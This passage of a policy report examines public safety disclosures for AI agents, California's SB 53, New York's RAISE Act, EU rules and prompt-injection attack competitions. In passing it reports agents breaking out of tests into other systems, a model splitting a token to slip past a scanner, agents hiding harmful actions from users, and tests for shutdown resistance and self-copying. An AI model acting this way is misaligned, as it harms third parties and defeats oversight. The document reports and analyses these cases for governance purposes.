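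Some published entries show that products are hard to sort this way. In the AI Agent Index's *Agentforce* entry, the field for stop mechanisms lists the user's ability to decline an action, which is an approval gate. The same field in the *AI Agents* entry, which covers ServiceNow's product, describes the agent showing some of its reasoning before it answers, which may help a user notice a problem but does not stop the agent. If either product is counted among the 20, that number is too high.

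The figure for usage monitoring is also easy to misread. The field covers activity tracking and usage patterns, and the entry for Claude Code is only that users can see how much of the model's context (the text it can handle at once) they have used. Developers of the 12 products counted as having no usage monitoring may still watch closely for misuse. The row on action traces is more useful for finding out what an agent did.

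One of the eight safety fields lists known incidents, so a blank there may mean that there were none to report. Claude Code has all eight fields filled partly because a hacking group misused it. Manus has only one filled, and that one apparently records a problem, since Staufer and colleagues list Manus among the products with known incidents or security concerns. But the incidents field makes little difference to the total. Eight products had known incidents or concerns, so the field can account for at most 22 of the 135 blanks. Without it, at least 113 of the remaining 210 fields (54 per cent) are blank.

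### "None found" and "none"

In the 2025 edition, "none found" means that the researchers found no public information, and "none" means that they confirmed the control or document does not exist. A product marked "none found" for sandboxing may have an excellent sandbox that its developer never described, whereas "none" would give a buyer a reason to keep the product away from sensitive files. However, Staufer and colleagues' chart of all 1,350 fields uses the same colour for both, so the total of 227 may include some confirmed absences.

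Retellings of the index's results easily lose the distinction between a company that hides its test results and one that never ran the tests. *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the University of Cambridge's summary of the index, describes developers as "withholding evidence" of their safety practices. Some probably are, but the index does not show which ones.

The 2025 entry for Salesforce's Agentforce has "none found" for both internal safety evaluations and third-party testing, but someone had probably tested the product. A text in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes design reviews and penetration testing by Salesforce's security team, "specifically for Agentforce". Salesforce may have supplied this text after the index closed, and a general description without results might not have satisfied the researchers anyway.

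The counts for controls are therefore best read as minimums. If the documents are accurate, at least nine of the 30 products had a sandbox at the end of 2025, and the true number could be much higher.

Even the best-known figure from the index, the number of agents with their own system cards, is uncertain. Staufer and colleagues give four in their findings, but in their case study of ChatGPT agent they call it one of only two, alongside Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They don't explain the difference, though the lower number may count only stand-alone cards. The Claude Code entry, which they print in full, takes its internal results, outside testing and evaluated risks from the system card for the model Claude Opus 4.5. Researchers were instructed to exclude tests of a model alone unless these were properly put in context, so counting Claude Code among the four was a matter of judgement.

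Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is also hard to count, because none of the 30 entries has that name. Google's three entries are Gemini, Gemini CLI and Gemini Enterprise. A strict count of listed products with their own card could therefore be as low as one. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, on the index's website, gives the more generous count of four among the 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy". By any of these counts, most of the agents lack a card.

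### Why the two editions do not form a trend

The 2024 edition had a field for know-your-customer measures and other restrictions on customers. The 2025 edition has no separate field for these, and the closest is "Governance documents analysis", which covers terms of service, privacy policies and usage restrictions. For Claude Code, this field contains only the names of three sources, including the usage policy. For Agentforce, it describes terms that vary by type of user and compliance pages organised by topic and region. Neither entry includes information on whether the company checks who its customers are.

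Casper and colleagues also published no total for the question in their 2024 findings, so neither edition shows how many agent developers verify their customers. The 2025 edition could not capture a change such as OpenAI introducing organisation verification in April 2025.

Only nine fields in the 2025 edition are unchanged from 2024. Another 16 are derived from old fields, 16 are new, and four hold the data the researchers used to select products. The researchers also deleted eight old fields and changed how they recorded missing information, as the two entries for Salesforce's product show. The earlier entry is *Agentforce Agents* in the AI Agent Index.

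| Question | 2024 entry | 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on customers | "None" | No separate field |
| Stopping the agent | "Unknown" | User can decline to approve actions |
| Internal safety evaluations | "None" | "None found" |
| Outside testing | Unnamed vendors simulated attacks | "None found" |

The change in the last row is more likely to come from the researchers applying a different standard or looking at different pages than from Salesforce ending its use of outside testers. "None" was also less reliable in 2024, when Casper and colleagues wrote "None" or "Unknown" whenever they had no information. The 2024 Salesforce entry has "None" for customer and usage restrictions, although another field lists a Salesforce acceptable use policy for AI. It also has "None" for safety evaluations, although its red-teaming section records that Salesforce tried more than 8,000 adversarial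 inputs on its agents.

The choice of products matters just as much. In 2024, 19 per cent of systems had a safety policy, and in 2025 half of the products referred to an AI safety framework. If the 2025 edition had kept only 30 of the original 67 systems, including all 13 that had a policy, the share would have risen to 43 per cent even if no developer had published anything new. The actual selection also favoured companies with policies, because one way to qualify was to have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose signatories promised to publish a safety framework.

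In June 2026, the website that Casper and colleagues started still presented the 2025 edition as the latest. That edition's information ends on 31 December 2025, before OpenAI launched dots and OpenClaw became widely known. To establish a useful trend, someone would need to revisit the same products with the same questions, which the archived sources for both editions should make possible.

### Scores for the companies behind the models

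Nearly all of the 30 agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so three model providers' usage policies apply to much of the market. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 such companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. Klyman joined Google, one of the 13, in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores.

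Companies scored an average of 41 out of 100 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney lowest, with 14 each. The scores cover disclosures about each company's main model and company practices, not its agents. The model assessed was o3 for OpenAI and Claude 4 for Anthropic, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

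A company can be very open about its model and still leave out a basic fact about the agent it sells. IBM has the highest score in the three-year history of the transparency index, but its agent product, watsonx, is one of the four autonomous products for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop control.

The method also limits what readers can learn about enforcement from a score. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, Anthropic earns a point for publishing the name of its web crawler and explaining how site owners can opt out, whether or not the crawler always obeys. Staufer and colleagues record the same policy in their entry for Claude Code, but add that some site operators reported crawling that appeared to ignore their preferences. Similarly, a company that had never closed an account could earn a point for describing how it enforces its usage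 policy.

Counting what companies report about violations would come closer to measuring enforcement. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers four kinds of public reporting by 13 model providers. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) says that one of the four is the reporting of incidents and policy violations, and that two researchers reviewed more than 150 documents. Partnership on AI describes progress as uneven. Even a complete report of violations would include only those the provider had detected.

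Like the AI Agent Index, the transparency index is hard to use for tracking trends. The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but the team had changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. Companies' rankings within a year are a little safer to compare, since the same indicators applied to every company. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025, while Anthropic rose from fifth to second.

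The share of companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Anthropic did not submit one in 2025, so the Stanford team gathered the company's information by hand, with help from an AI agent. Anthropic still rose in the rankings, which suggests that a company can score well without submitting a report.

### Grading the evidence as well as the disclosure

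In these indexes, a sentence on a marketing page can fill the same field as a long test report. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that separates the two. The system grades one released version of an agent on 40 capabilities, such as limiting how long a run can continue, controlling consequential actions and protecting secrets. Each capability gets a rating from 0 to 3 and a separate grade for the strength of the evidence, with documentation lowest and independent testing highest. Language models do the rating, and fixed rules turn the ratings into a level from 0 to 7 "stripes".

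An agent can get the first two stripes on the basis of code and documents, but any higher level requires someone to have observed its safety behaviours in actual runs. Naik and colleagues applied the system to 30 public code repositories without running the agents, so under their rules no agent could get more than two stripes. Seventeen got one stripe and one got two. The system could not determine a level for the other 12 because the judging models lacked the files they needed.

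The two-stripe ceiling is therefore a design decision, not a finding about these agents. It is sensible because code can show that an approval gate exists, but not that it was switched on or stopped a bad payment. Under the same rule, none of the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index could earn more than two stripes on the evidence in its entry, not even Claude Code. Outsiders also cannot read the code of 23 of them, because it is fully closed. OpenClaw's code is open, so anyone could at least grade it up to two stripes.

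The levels deserve little weight for now, because Naik and colleagues revised their rules after seeing the first results and have not yet validated the levels. They say their findings describe the grading system, not the quality of the repositories.

Naik and colleagues' tests of consistency are more useful. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the researchers changed which evidence the models saw. Two teams of researchers reading different help pages could therefore easily disagree about the same product, as the Agentforce entries suggest.

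### Whether developers can game an index

A developer who knows an index's questions can publish just enough to answer them. Casper and colleagues did not turn their index into a scorecard partly because they worried about this kind of selective disclosure. The fields with information in the 2025 edition average 14 words, so a developer could fill most of a product's safety fields with one page of general statements without changing the product.

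Any company can adopt a safety framework, but it has to run tests before it can honestly publish results, so results are harder to fake. In the 2025 edition, 15 of the 30 products referred to a safety framework and only five disclosed internal safety results. Staufer and colleagues interpret this pattern as a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish broad principles but are selective about publishing the evidence needed to judge the risks. If a later edition has far fewer blanks overall but just as many for test results, gaming would be a likely explanation.

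The people who run an index can respond by demanding more detail, as the Stanford team did in 2025, but scores from different years are then no longer comparable. They could preserve some comparability by keeping a few old questions unchanged alongside stricter new ones. They could also test a few randomly chosen published claims each year, so that a company publishing a false one would risk being caught.

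Gaming a count can still produce useful disclosures. A company that announces a stop button only to fill a blank in the count has made a specific claim, and a customer who cannot find the button can complain. A vague statement, such as a claim to follow industry best practice, is worse because it earns credit without committing the company to anything.

### Reasons to withhold information

Companies have two legitimate reasons to withhold some details of their controls. Some details would help attackers, which is why OpenAI shortened its public account of the safeguards on dots. Others are trade secrets, such as methods for training models to resist prompt injection, which may be expensive to develop. The strength of these reasons depends on the information.

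| Information | Value to an attacker | Value to a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Whether users can stop the agent | Almost none | None; any customer can find out |
| Whether the agent runs in a sandbox | Little | Little |
| Who tested the agent, and for what | Little | Little |
| How often each type of attack succeeds | Some; it shows where to try first | Some |
| The exact rules and thresholds of a misuse filter | High | High |

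Most of the blank fields in the safety category of the AI Agent Index concern sandboxing and safety testing. A company could fill in the fields on guardrails, sandboxing and outside testing without revealing how its filters work. Several competitors already publish this information, so it is hard to argue that it is a valuable secret.

The argument that disclosure helps attackers is strongest for success rates. If a developer reports that attacks through calendar invitations succeed ten times as often as attacks through email, attackers will start with calendars. But a determined attacker can open an account and find this out by testing the agent, while a small company choosing an agent usually has neither the skill nor the time. Withholding these rates therefore tends to hurt buyers more than attackers. A developer can reduce the risk of publishing by fixing a weakness first, or by reporting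 a combined rate for several routes, although that can also hide the weak route from buyers.

Staufer and colleagues considered whether their index might direct attackers to poorly protected products. They decided the benefits outweighed the risk, because they used only public information and revealed no new vulnerabilities. That is a good defence of an index, but it does not settle what developers should disclose, since they would be releasing new information.

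Neither reason explains why so many products have no public statement about something as simple as a sandbox. This may be partly because nobody asked, since business customers' security questionnaires usually concentrate on data protection. Developers may also be legally cautious. If a company states that its agent never pays without approval, an injured customer can quote that statement in court.

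Companies can also share sensitive details privately with a regulator, or with an auditor bound to confidentiality. Partnership on AI observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, but argues that it cannot by itself create the trust that public information does. Private disclosure suits the last row of the table well. It does little for a supplier whose invoice an agent has paid to the wrong account, because the supplier cannot see what the company told the regulator.

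## What the law makes developers disclose

An agent developer that left a field blank in the AI Agent Index usually broke no law. But in September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires the few companies that train the largest models to publish certain safety information and penalises some false statements. New York has copied most of that law. The European Union has a much broader law, but only part of it applies so far. Legislators wrote these laws for large models or particular uses, so it isn't obvious how far they apply to an agent that pays invoices.

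### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The developer itself must have used more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A company that adapts somebody else's model with a little extra training therefore appears to fall outside the law. So does one that only builds on a model, as HubSpot does with Breeze. OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents that run on their own models, so SB 53 applies to Codex and Claude Code through the models they run on.

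A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors, and how it deals with serious incidents and with models that get around oversight inside the company. For each new model, it must also publish a transparency report with basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, and "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". The report must also summarise the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part. A system card that contains all this counts as the report, so a company that already publishes cards may have little to add.

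Of the three kinds of control, only customer restrictions have their own item on the lists. Companies have to disclose only "generally applicable" restrictions, so they could probably leave out special arrangements such as those Anthropic may make with government customers. They also don't have to disclose whether they check who their customers are. They have to disclose guardrails only as measures against catastrophic risk. Neither list includes stop controls, though a company might describe one when it explains how it responds to incidents.

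The law sets a very high threshold for catastrophic risk. It covers only cases where a model would foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Theft by false pretence is one of the listed crimes, but an agent sending $100,000 supplier payments to a forger would have to send more than 10,000 of them in one incident to reach the damage threshold.

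Developers' frameworks follow this scope. Anthropic published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025 to meet the law, and it covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It does not cover when Claude Code asks for approval, so buyers have to look elsewhere for that information.

### False statements and confidential reports

SB 53 probably matters most because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt. The ban does not cover OpenAI's assurance that Operator would ask before buying anything, because an unapproved grocery purchase is not a catastrophic risk, although ordinary consumer law might apply.

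Only the state's attorney general can sue under these provisions, for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that makes a false statement breaks the law without facing this fine.

The attorney general can also seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but the company writes the promise and has a reason to keep it vague. It would be much harder to show that a company broke a promise to respond in a timely way than a promise to halt a model within 35 seconds.

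Developers give much of the most interesting information only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries, by default every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger. California's public records law does not cover these reports. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated incident information. Companies may also redact their public documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

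Many incidents do not have to be reported to the state. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says developers must report only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialised. The law has one more category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it.

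The intrusion into Hugging Face caused no reported injuries and presumably far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could also argue that the exclusion for tests applies, since its agents were in a cybersecurity evaluation. The model that split a token to get it past a scanner is a harder case. It was working around a control, but it told the user in its comments what it was doing, so a lawyer could dispute that it deceived anyone. In both cases the company makes the first judgement about whether to report, and the public does not see its reasoning.

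### What California left out

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The table compares its text, as given in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), with the law that replaced it.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model | Developer must be able to shut it down promptly and publish the conditions for doing so | No requirement |
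| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit of compliance, with a published report | Developer describes how it uses third parties |
| Tracing harm | Reasonable care that a model's actions can be attributed to it | No requirement |
| Customer checks | Operators of large computing clusters identify customers able to train such a model | No requirement |
| Reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
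| Largest penalty on a developer | 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, then 30%, if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

The shutdown duty covered training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled, but not copies on other people's computers. It would not have given the machinery maker a way to stop its own invoice agent, because a full shutdown takes the model away from everyone. Outsiders would have benefited mainly from the published conditions for a shutdown. Having to write those conditions down in advance might have spared OpenAI's staff their confusion over the training run that reached the internet in September 2026.

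The duty to make actions traceable would also have been useful, for instance after the Hugging Face intrusion. The customer checks were less relevant to agents because they applied to people renting enough computing power to train a very large model.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that SB 53 kept the claims about catastrophic risk from its predecessor, SB 1047, but removed the means of verifying them. This is fair on audits and shutdown but slightly too strong on penalties, which SB 53 reduced rather than abolished. SB 1047's auditors would also have checked whether a developer complied with the law, not certified its model as safe.

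Newsom objected that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted in Digital Trends, *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*). A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency. An earlier draft would have introduced independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the final law against ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. Newsom's concern also applies to SB 53, because readers may assume that a published framework has been checked.

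### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53 but was amended to be nearly the same. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The thresholds for computing power and revenue, the two required public documents and the ban on false statements all match SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that California's text replaced much of the original bill, but that several important New York provisions remain.

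The bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) still differs from California's law in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they determine that one has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. It also requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California requires only a description of the company's approach. The words "in detail" may give a regulator grounds to reject a vague document.

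New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law, with broad power to make rules. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years. Any future requirement to disclose approval gates or stop controls would probably come from the office's rules, because the Act itself covers agents no more than SB 53 does.

Under New York's RAISE Act, the state's attorney general can sue a large developer for making a false statement, with penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the original figures were $10 million and $30 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains that the Act creates no private right of action, so a supplier who lost money because of a false statement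 could not sue under it.

### Europe, South Korea and Singapore

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring the controls themselves. For "high-risk" systems, Article 14 requires providers to build in human oversight, including a way to override the system or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions covering the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks, the oversight measures and how to read its logs. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, providers must also enter these instructions in a public EU database, which would give outsiders a document that many agent developers do not publish today.

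Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. High-risk uses include hiring, judging a person's creditworthiness and pricing their health insurance. Paying suppliers is not listed, so the rules probably would not cover the machinery maker's agent, but they would cover a similar agent that screened job applicants. The developer of a general-purpose agent can try to avoid the rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms. A deployer that puts the agent to such a use anyway may take on the provider's legal duties.

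The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. Even once the rules apply, a stop button described in a system's documents may not work well. Seth and Sankarapu similarly object that another part of Article 14 calls for overseers to "correctly interpret" a system's output but provides no way to verify that they can.

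The EU's duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A provider must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. OpenAI must therefore give HubSpot some information by law, but HubSpot's customers have no right to see it. The EU's AI Office can ask for fuller technical documentation. The public gets a summary of the training data, which is little help in judging whether an agent will handle a payment safely. Providers of the most powerful models, by default those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the authorities.

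South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires businesses to tell users about certain uses of AI, and calls for risk management, human oversight and documentation where AI could strongly affect people's lives, as in lending or medical care. The act can cover agents used for such purposes. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

Singapore published a framework specifically for agents in the same month. It recommends limiting what an agent can access, deciding which actions need a person's approval, and monitoring the agent while it runs. These are very close to the controls a buyer would ask about, but the framework is voluntary.

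| Instrument | Who discloses | To whom | Penalty for false information | Does it reach agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers, mostly large ones | Public; some reports only to the state | Up to $1 million, large developers only | Through the model |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies | Public; some reports only to the state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Through the model |
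| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Providers of systems for listed uses | Deployers, authorities and partly the public | For misleading authorities, up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | Yes, for listed uses |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers | AI Office and companies building on the model; a little to the public | For misleading the Commission, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Through the model |
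| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses supplying AI | Mostly users and the government | No specific one; small fines for some other breaches | Yes, depending on use |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Nobody has to | Nobody in particular | None | Yes |

### California's proposed shutdown power

On 18 September 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems, Newsom signed an executive order that returned to some of the ideas he had vetoed. It asked state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, and to consider an emergency shutoff for frontier models, independent checks of companies' safety frameworks, and a wider range of reportable incidents. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) says one idea under study was to place independent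 assessors inside the companies.

Newsom's order did not itself require anyone to install a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. It told agencies to speed up two laws he had just signed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their work. An opinion piece in Gulf News cautions that asking for a shutoff does not establish that a reliable one exists.

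Newsom presented the agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. It proposes letting the state order a developer to halt a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed.

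According to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the developer would have to act first, and the state would step in only if the company could not or would not contain the problem. Companies would work with their cloud providers to prepare procedures for stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and limiting access. Independent specialists would regularly test these procedures, including whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to another server. However, according to the report, models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable.

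If this becomes law, it would improve considerably on SB 1047's shutdown duty, which relied on a yearly audit. Regular tests could show how long a halt takes and what keeps running afterwards. But the assessors would give their unredacted findings to state regulators, so a customer might learn only that a developer had passed.

To keep assessors independent, the report also recommends that California license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The report also recommends shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. SB 53 currently protects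 only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents.

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), a reprint of the governor's announcement, describes independent testing that companies would have to undergo throughout training, development and deployment. For now, all of this is a recommendation. California has no power to order a halt, and legislators cannot introduce bills until they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

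### Securities filings, subpoenas and lawsuits

Some disclosures come from laws that are not specific to AI. A company that offers shares to the public in the United States must describe the main risks to its business, and investors can sue over a material falsehood or omission. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 falls under these rules. The rules give a company a strong reason not to hide a serious problem, but they also encourage lawyers to warn about everything, because a warning helps the company's defence if the risk comes true. A company can therefore honestly state that its safeguards may fail without telling buyers which safeguard, how often, or in which product.

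A subpoena can require much more detail. In September 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into incidents involving its models, ITWeb reports. OpenAI had refused to send Congress its logs of the Hugging Face intrusion, but a company that ignores a subpoena risks a court order. The logs might show when the monitoring first detected something odd and who could have stopped the agents. However, documents produced in an investigation normally go to the attorney general's office, which may keep them confidential.

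Bonta sued OpenAI in November, the same week Newsom presented his recommendations. CalMatters describes the suit as an attempt to hold the company legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. Other state attorneys general had sued OpenAI earlier in the year, but mainly over ChatGPT's conversations with users, so California's case is the most likely to produce evidence about controls on agents. The complaint contains only one side's allegations, but if the case goes on, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Some of that material usually becomes public at trial, though many such cases settle first.

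### What legal duty has added so far

The law has added very little to what companies were already publishing about guardrails. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra can also serve as a transparency report under SB 53, and it contains useful figures on unauthorised payments, data leaks and prompt injection. But OpenAI could have left those figures out, because SB 53 requires summaries about catastrophic risk, and a model making the wrong purchase in a simulated office falls far short of that. OpenAI had also published a card for ChatGPT agent in July 2025, before SB 53 became law.

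The same is true of the other controls. No statute required OpenAI to describe Control Room, and SB 53's provision on use restrictions would not have required Anthropic to publish what a testing firm must show to get access to Mythos. Companies may publish such things partly because they expect stricter laws, or because staying silent became awkward after a year with many incidents. That would also be an effect of legal pressure, though nobody can measure it from the documents.

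Before SB 53, a model provider that falsely claimed to follow its safety framework on the largest risks mostly risked its reputation. Now California can fine it, and an employee who works on those risks has some protection when reporting it. A framework is therefore somewhat better evidence of what a provider does than a blog post is, at least on the subjects the law covers.

These laws also require the most from companies that already disclose the most. Anthropic must publish a framework, and its Claude Code already had the most complete safety entry in the 2025 AI Agent Index. HubSpot Breeze and n8n, which had no documented stop control in the same index, let customers build agents on other companies' models. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires such a business to state whether a customer can stop an agent.

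California's first annual summary of incidents, due from January 2027, should give the public some idea of what companies have reported to the state in confidence. It will combine the reports and leave out company names. A low count would be hard to interpret, because an intrusion as serious as the one at Hugging Face might not have counted as a reportable incident.

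## What outsiders find when they test agents

Outsiders can test how an agent responds to a forged invoice from a stranger, for example, instead of relying on what the company chooses to disclose. Most of them test a model rather than a commercial product. They connect the model to their own tools and instructions, often in a simulated mailbox or shop, without the approval gates and misuse filters that a developer puts around it. Their results are good evidence about guardrails trained into the model, such as resistance to prompt injection, but weak evidence about other guardrails.

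### Public attack competitions

In March and April 2025 Gray Swan, the company whose attacks OpenAI later used to test Astra, ran what was then the largest public competition to attack AI agents. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants tried to make unnamed models break their rules while doing simulated jobs, such as shopping for a customer or handling medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that participants got all 22 models to show every kind of forbidden behaviour on the list. Attacks hidden in outside material worked 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed into the chat. OpenAI's tests later showed the same pattern for GPT-5.6 Sol.

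Developers have since replaced those models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up test that Gray Swan ran on newer models, using only attacks hidden in outside material.

| | Spring 2025 | Successor, published March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Simulated scenarios | 44 | 41 |
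| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| What counted as a success | The agent broke a rule | The agent took a harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid it from the user |

About 3 per cent of attempts succeeded in each competition, but the second used a stricter definition of success and different models and scenarios, so the two figures can't be compared to judge progress over the year.

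The differences between models are more informative. In the successor, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time and attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.5 per cent. These are rates per attempt, whereas OpenAI's 8.5 per cent for Astra is the chance of a success within 15 attempts. Participants successfully attacked Opus at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini in all 37. Successful attacks on each model continued at a roughly steady rate, so participants had apparently not run out of ideas when the competition closed.

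These rates understate the risk to a buyer because they count only the harmful actions that the agent hid. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and hid it in about half of those. Opus hid about a quarter of its harmful actions, so its rate of 0.5 per cent implies that it acted harmfully in roughly 2 per cent of attempts. A payment to a forger is a loss even if the agent mentions it afterwards, although a clerk who learns of it at once may be able to recall the money.

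The results are too high in another respect, because participants could read the whole conversation before attacking and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom have this information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. They also ran most of the models with extended reasoning switched off, whereas many products leave it on. When they reran a selection of successful attacks on Kimi K2, 35 per cent worked without reasoning and 30 per cent with it, so the setting may matter a little.

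In the reruns, attacks that had beaten Opus worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on every other model from the competition, while attacks that had beaten the weakest models hardly ever worked on Opus. An agent developer that switches from a robust model to a cheaper, less robust one could therefore make its product much easier to attack without changing anything a customer can see.

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the paper's co-authors, so the competition was not fully independent of the companies it ranked. But participants saw the models under random names, which makes favouritism unlikely. A bigger problem is that outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, because Gray Swan published only 95 of the attacks. All 95 had succeeded against an open-weight Qwen model and failed against every closed model. Developers received the attacks on their own models, and UK AISI and its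 US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received everything. Gray Swan offers to run its full set of selected attacks on request.

Both competitions provide direct evidence on developers' claim that their models resist prompt injection, but they don't show whether ChatGPT agent asks before it completes a purchase. Standard sets of agent tests are often no better for checking such behaviour, because they lack the precise rules a tester needs to tell whether an agent has broken one. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of safety and security tests for agents and found that 61 per cent gave the agent no rules at all. Another 24 per cent gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word.

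### Tests by government institutes

In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US institute CAISI recommends red-teaming competitions partly because attackers keep adapting. CAISI had reached a similar view in early 2025 from its own experiments, which also suggested that repeating an attack gives a more realistic result than trying it once.

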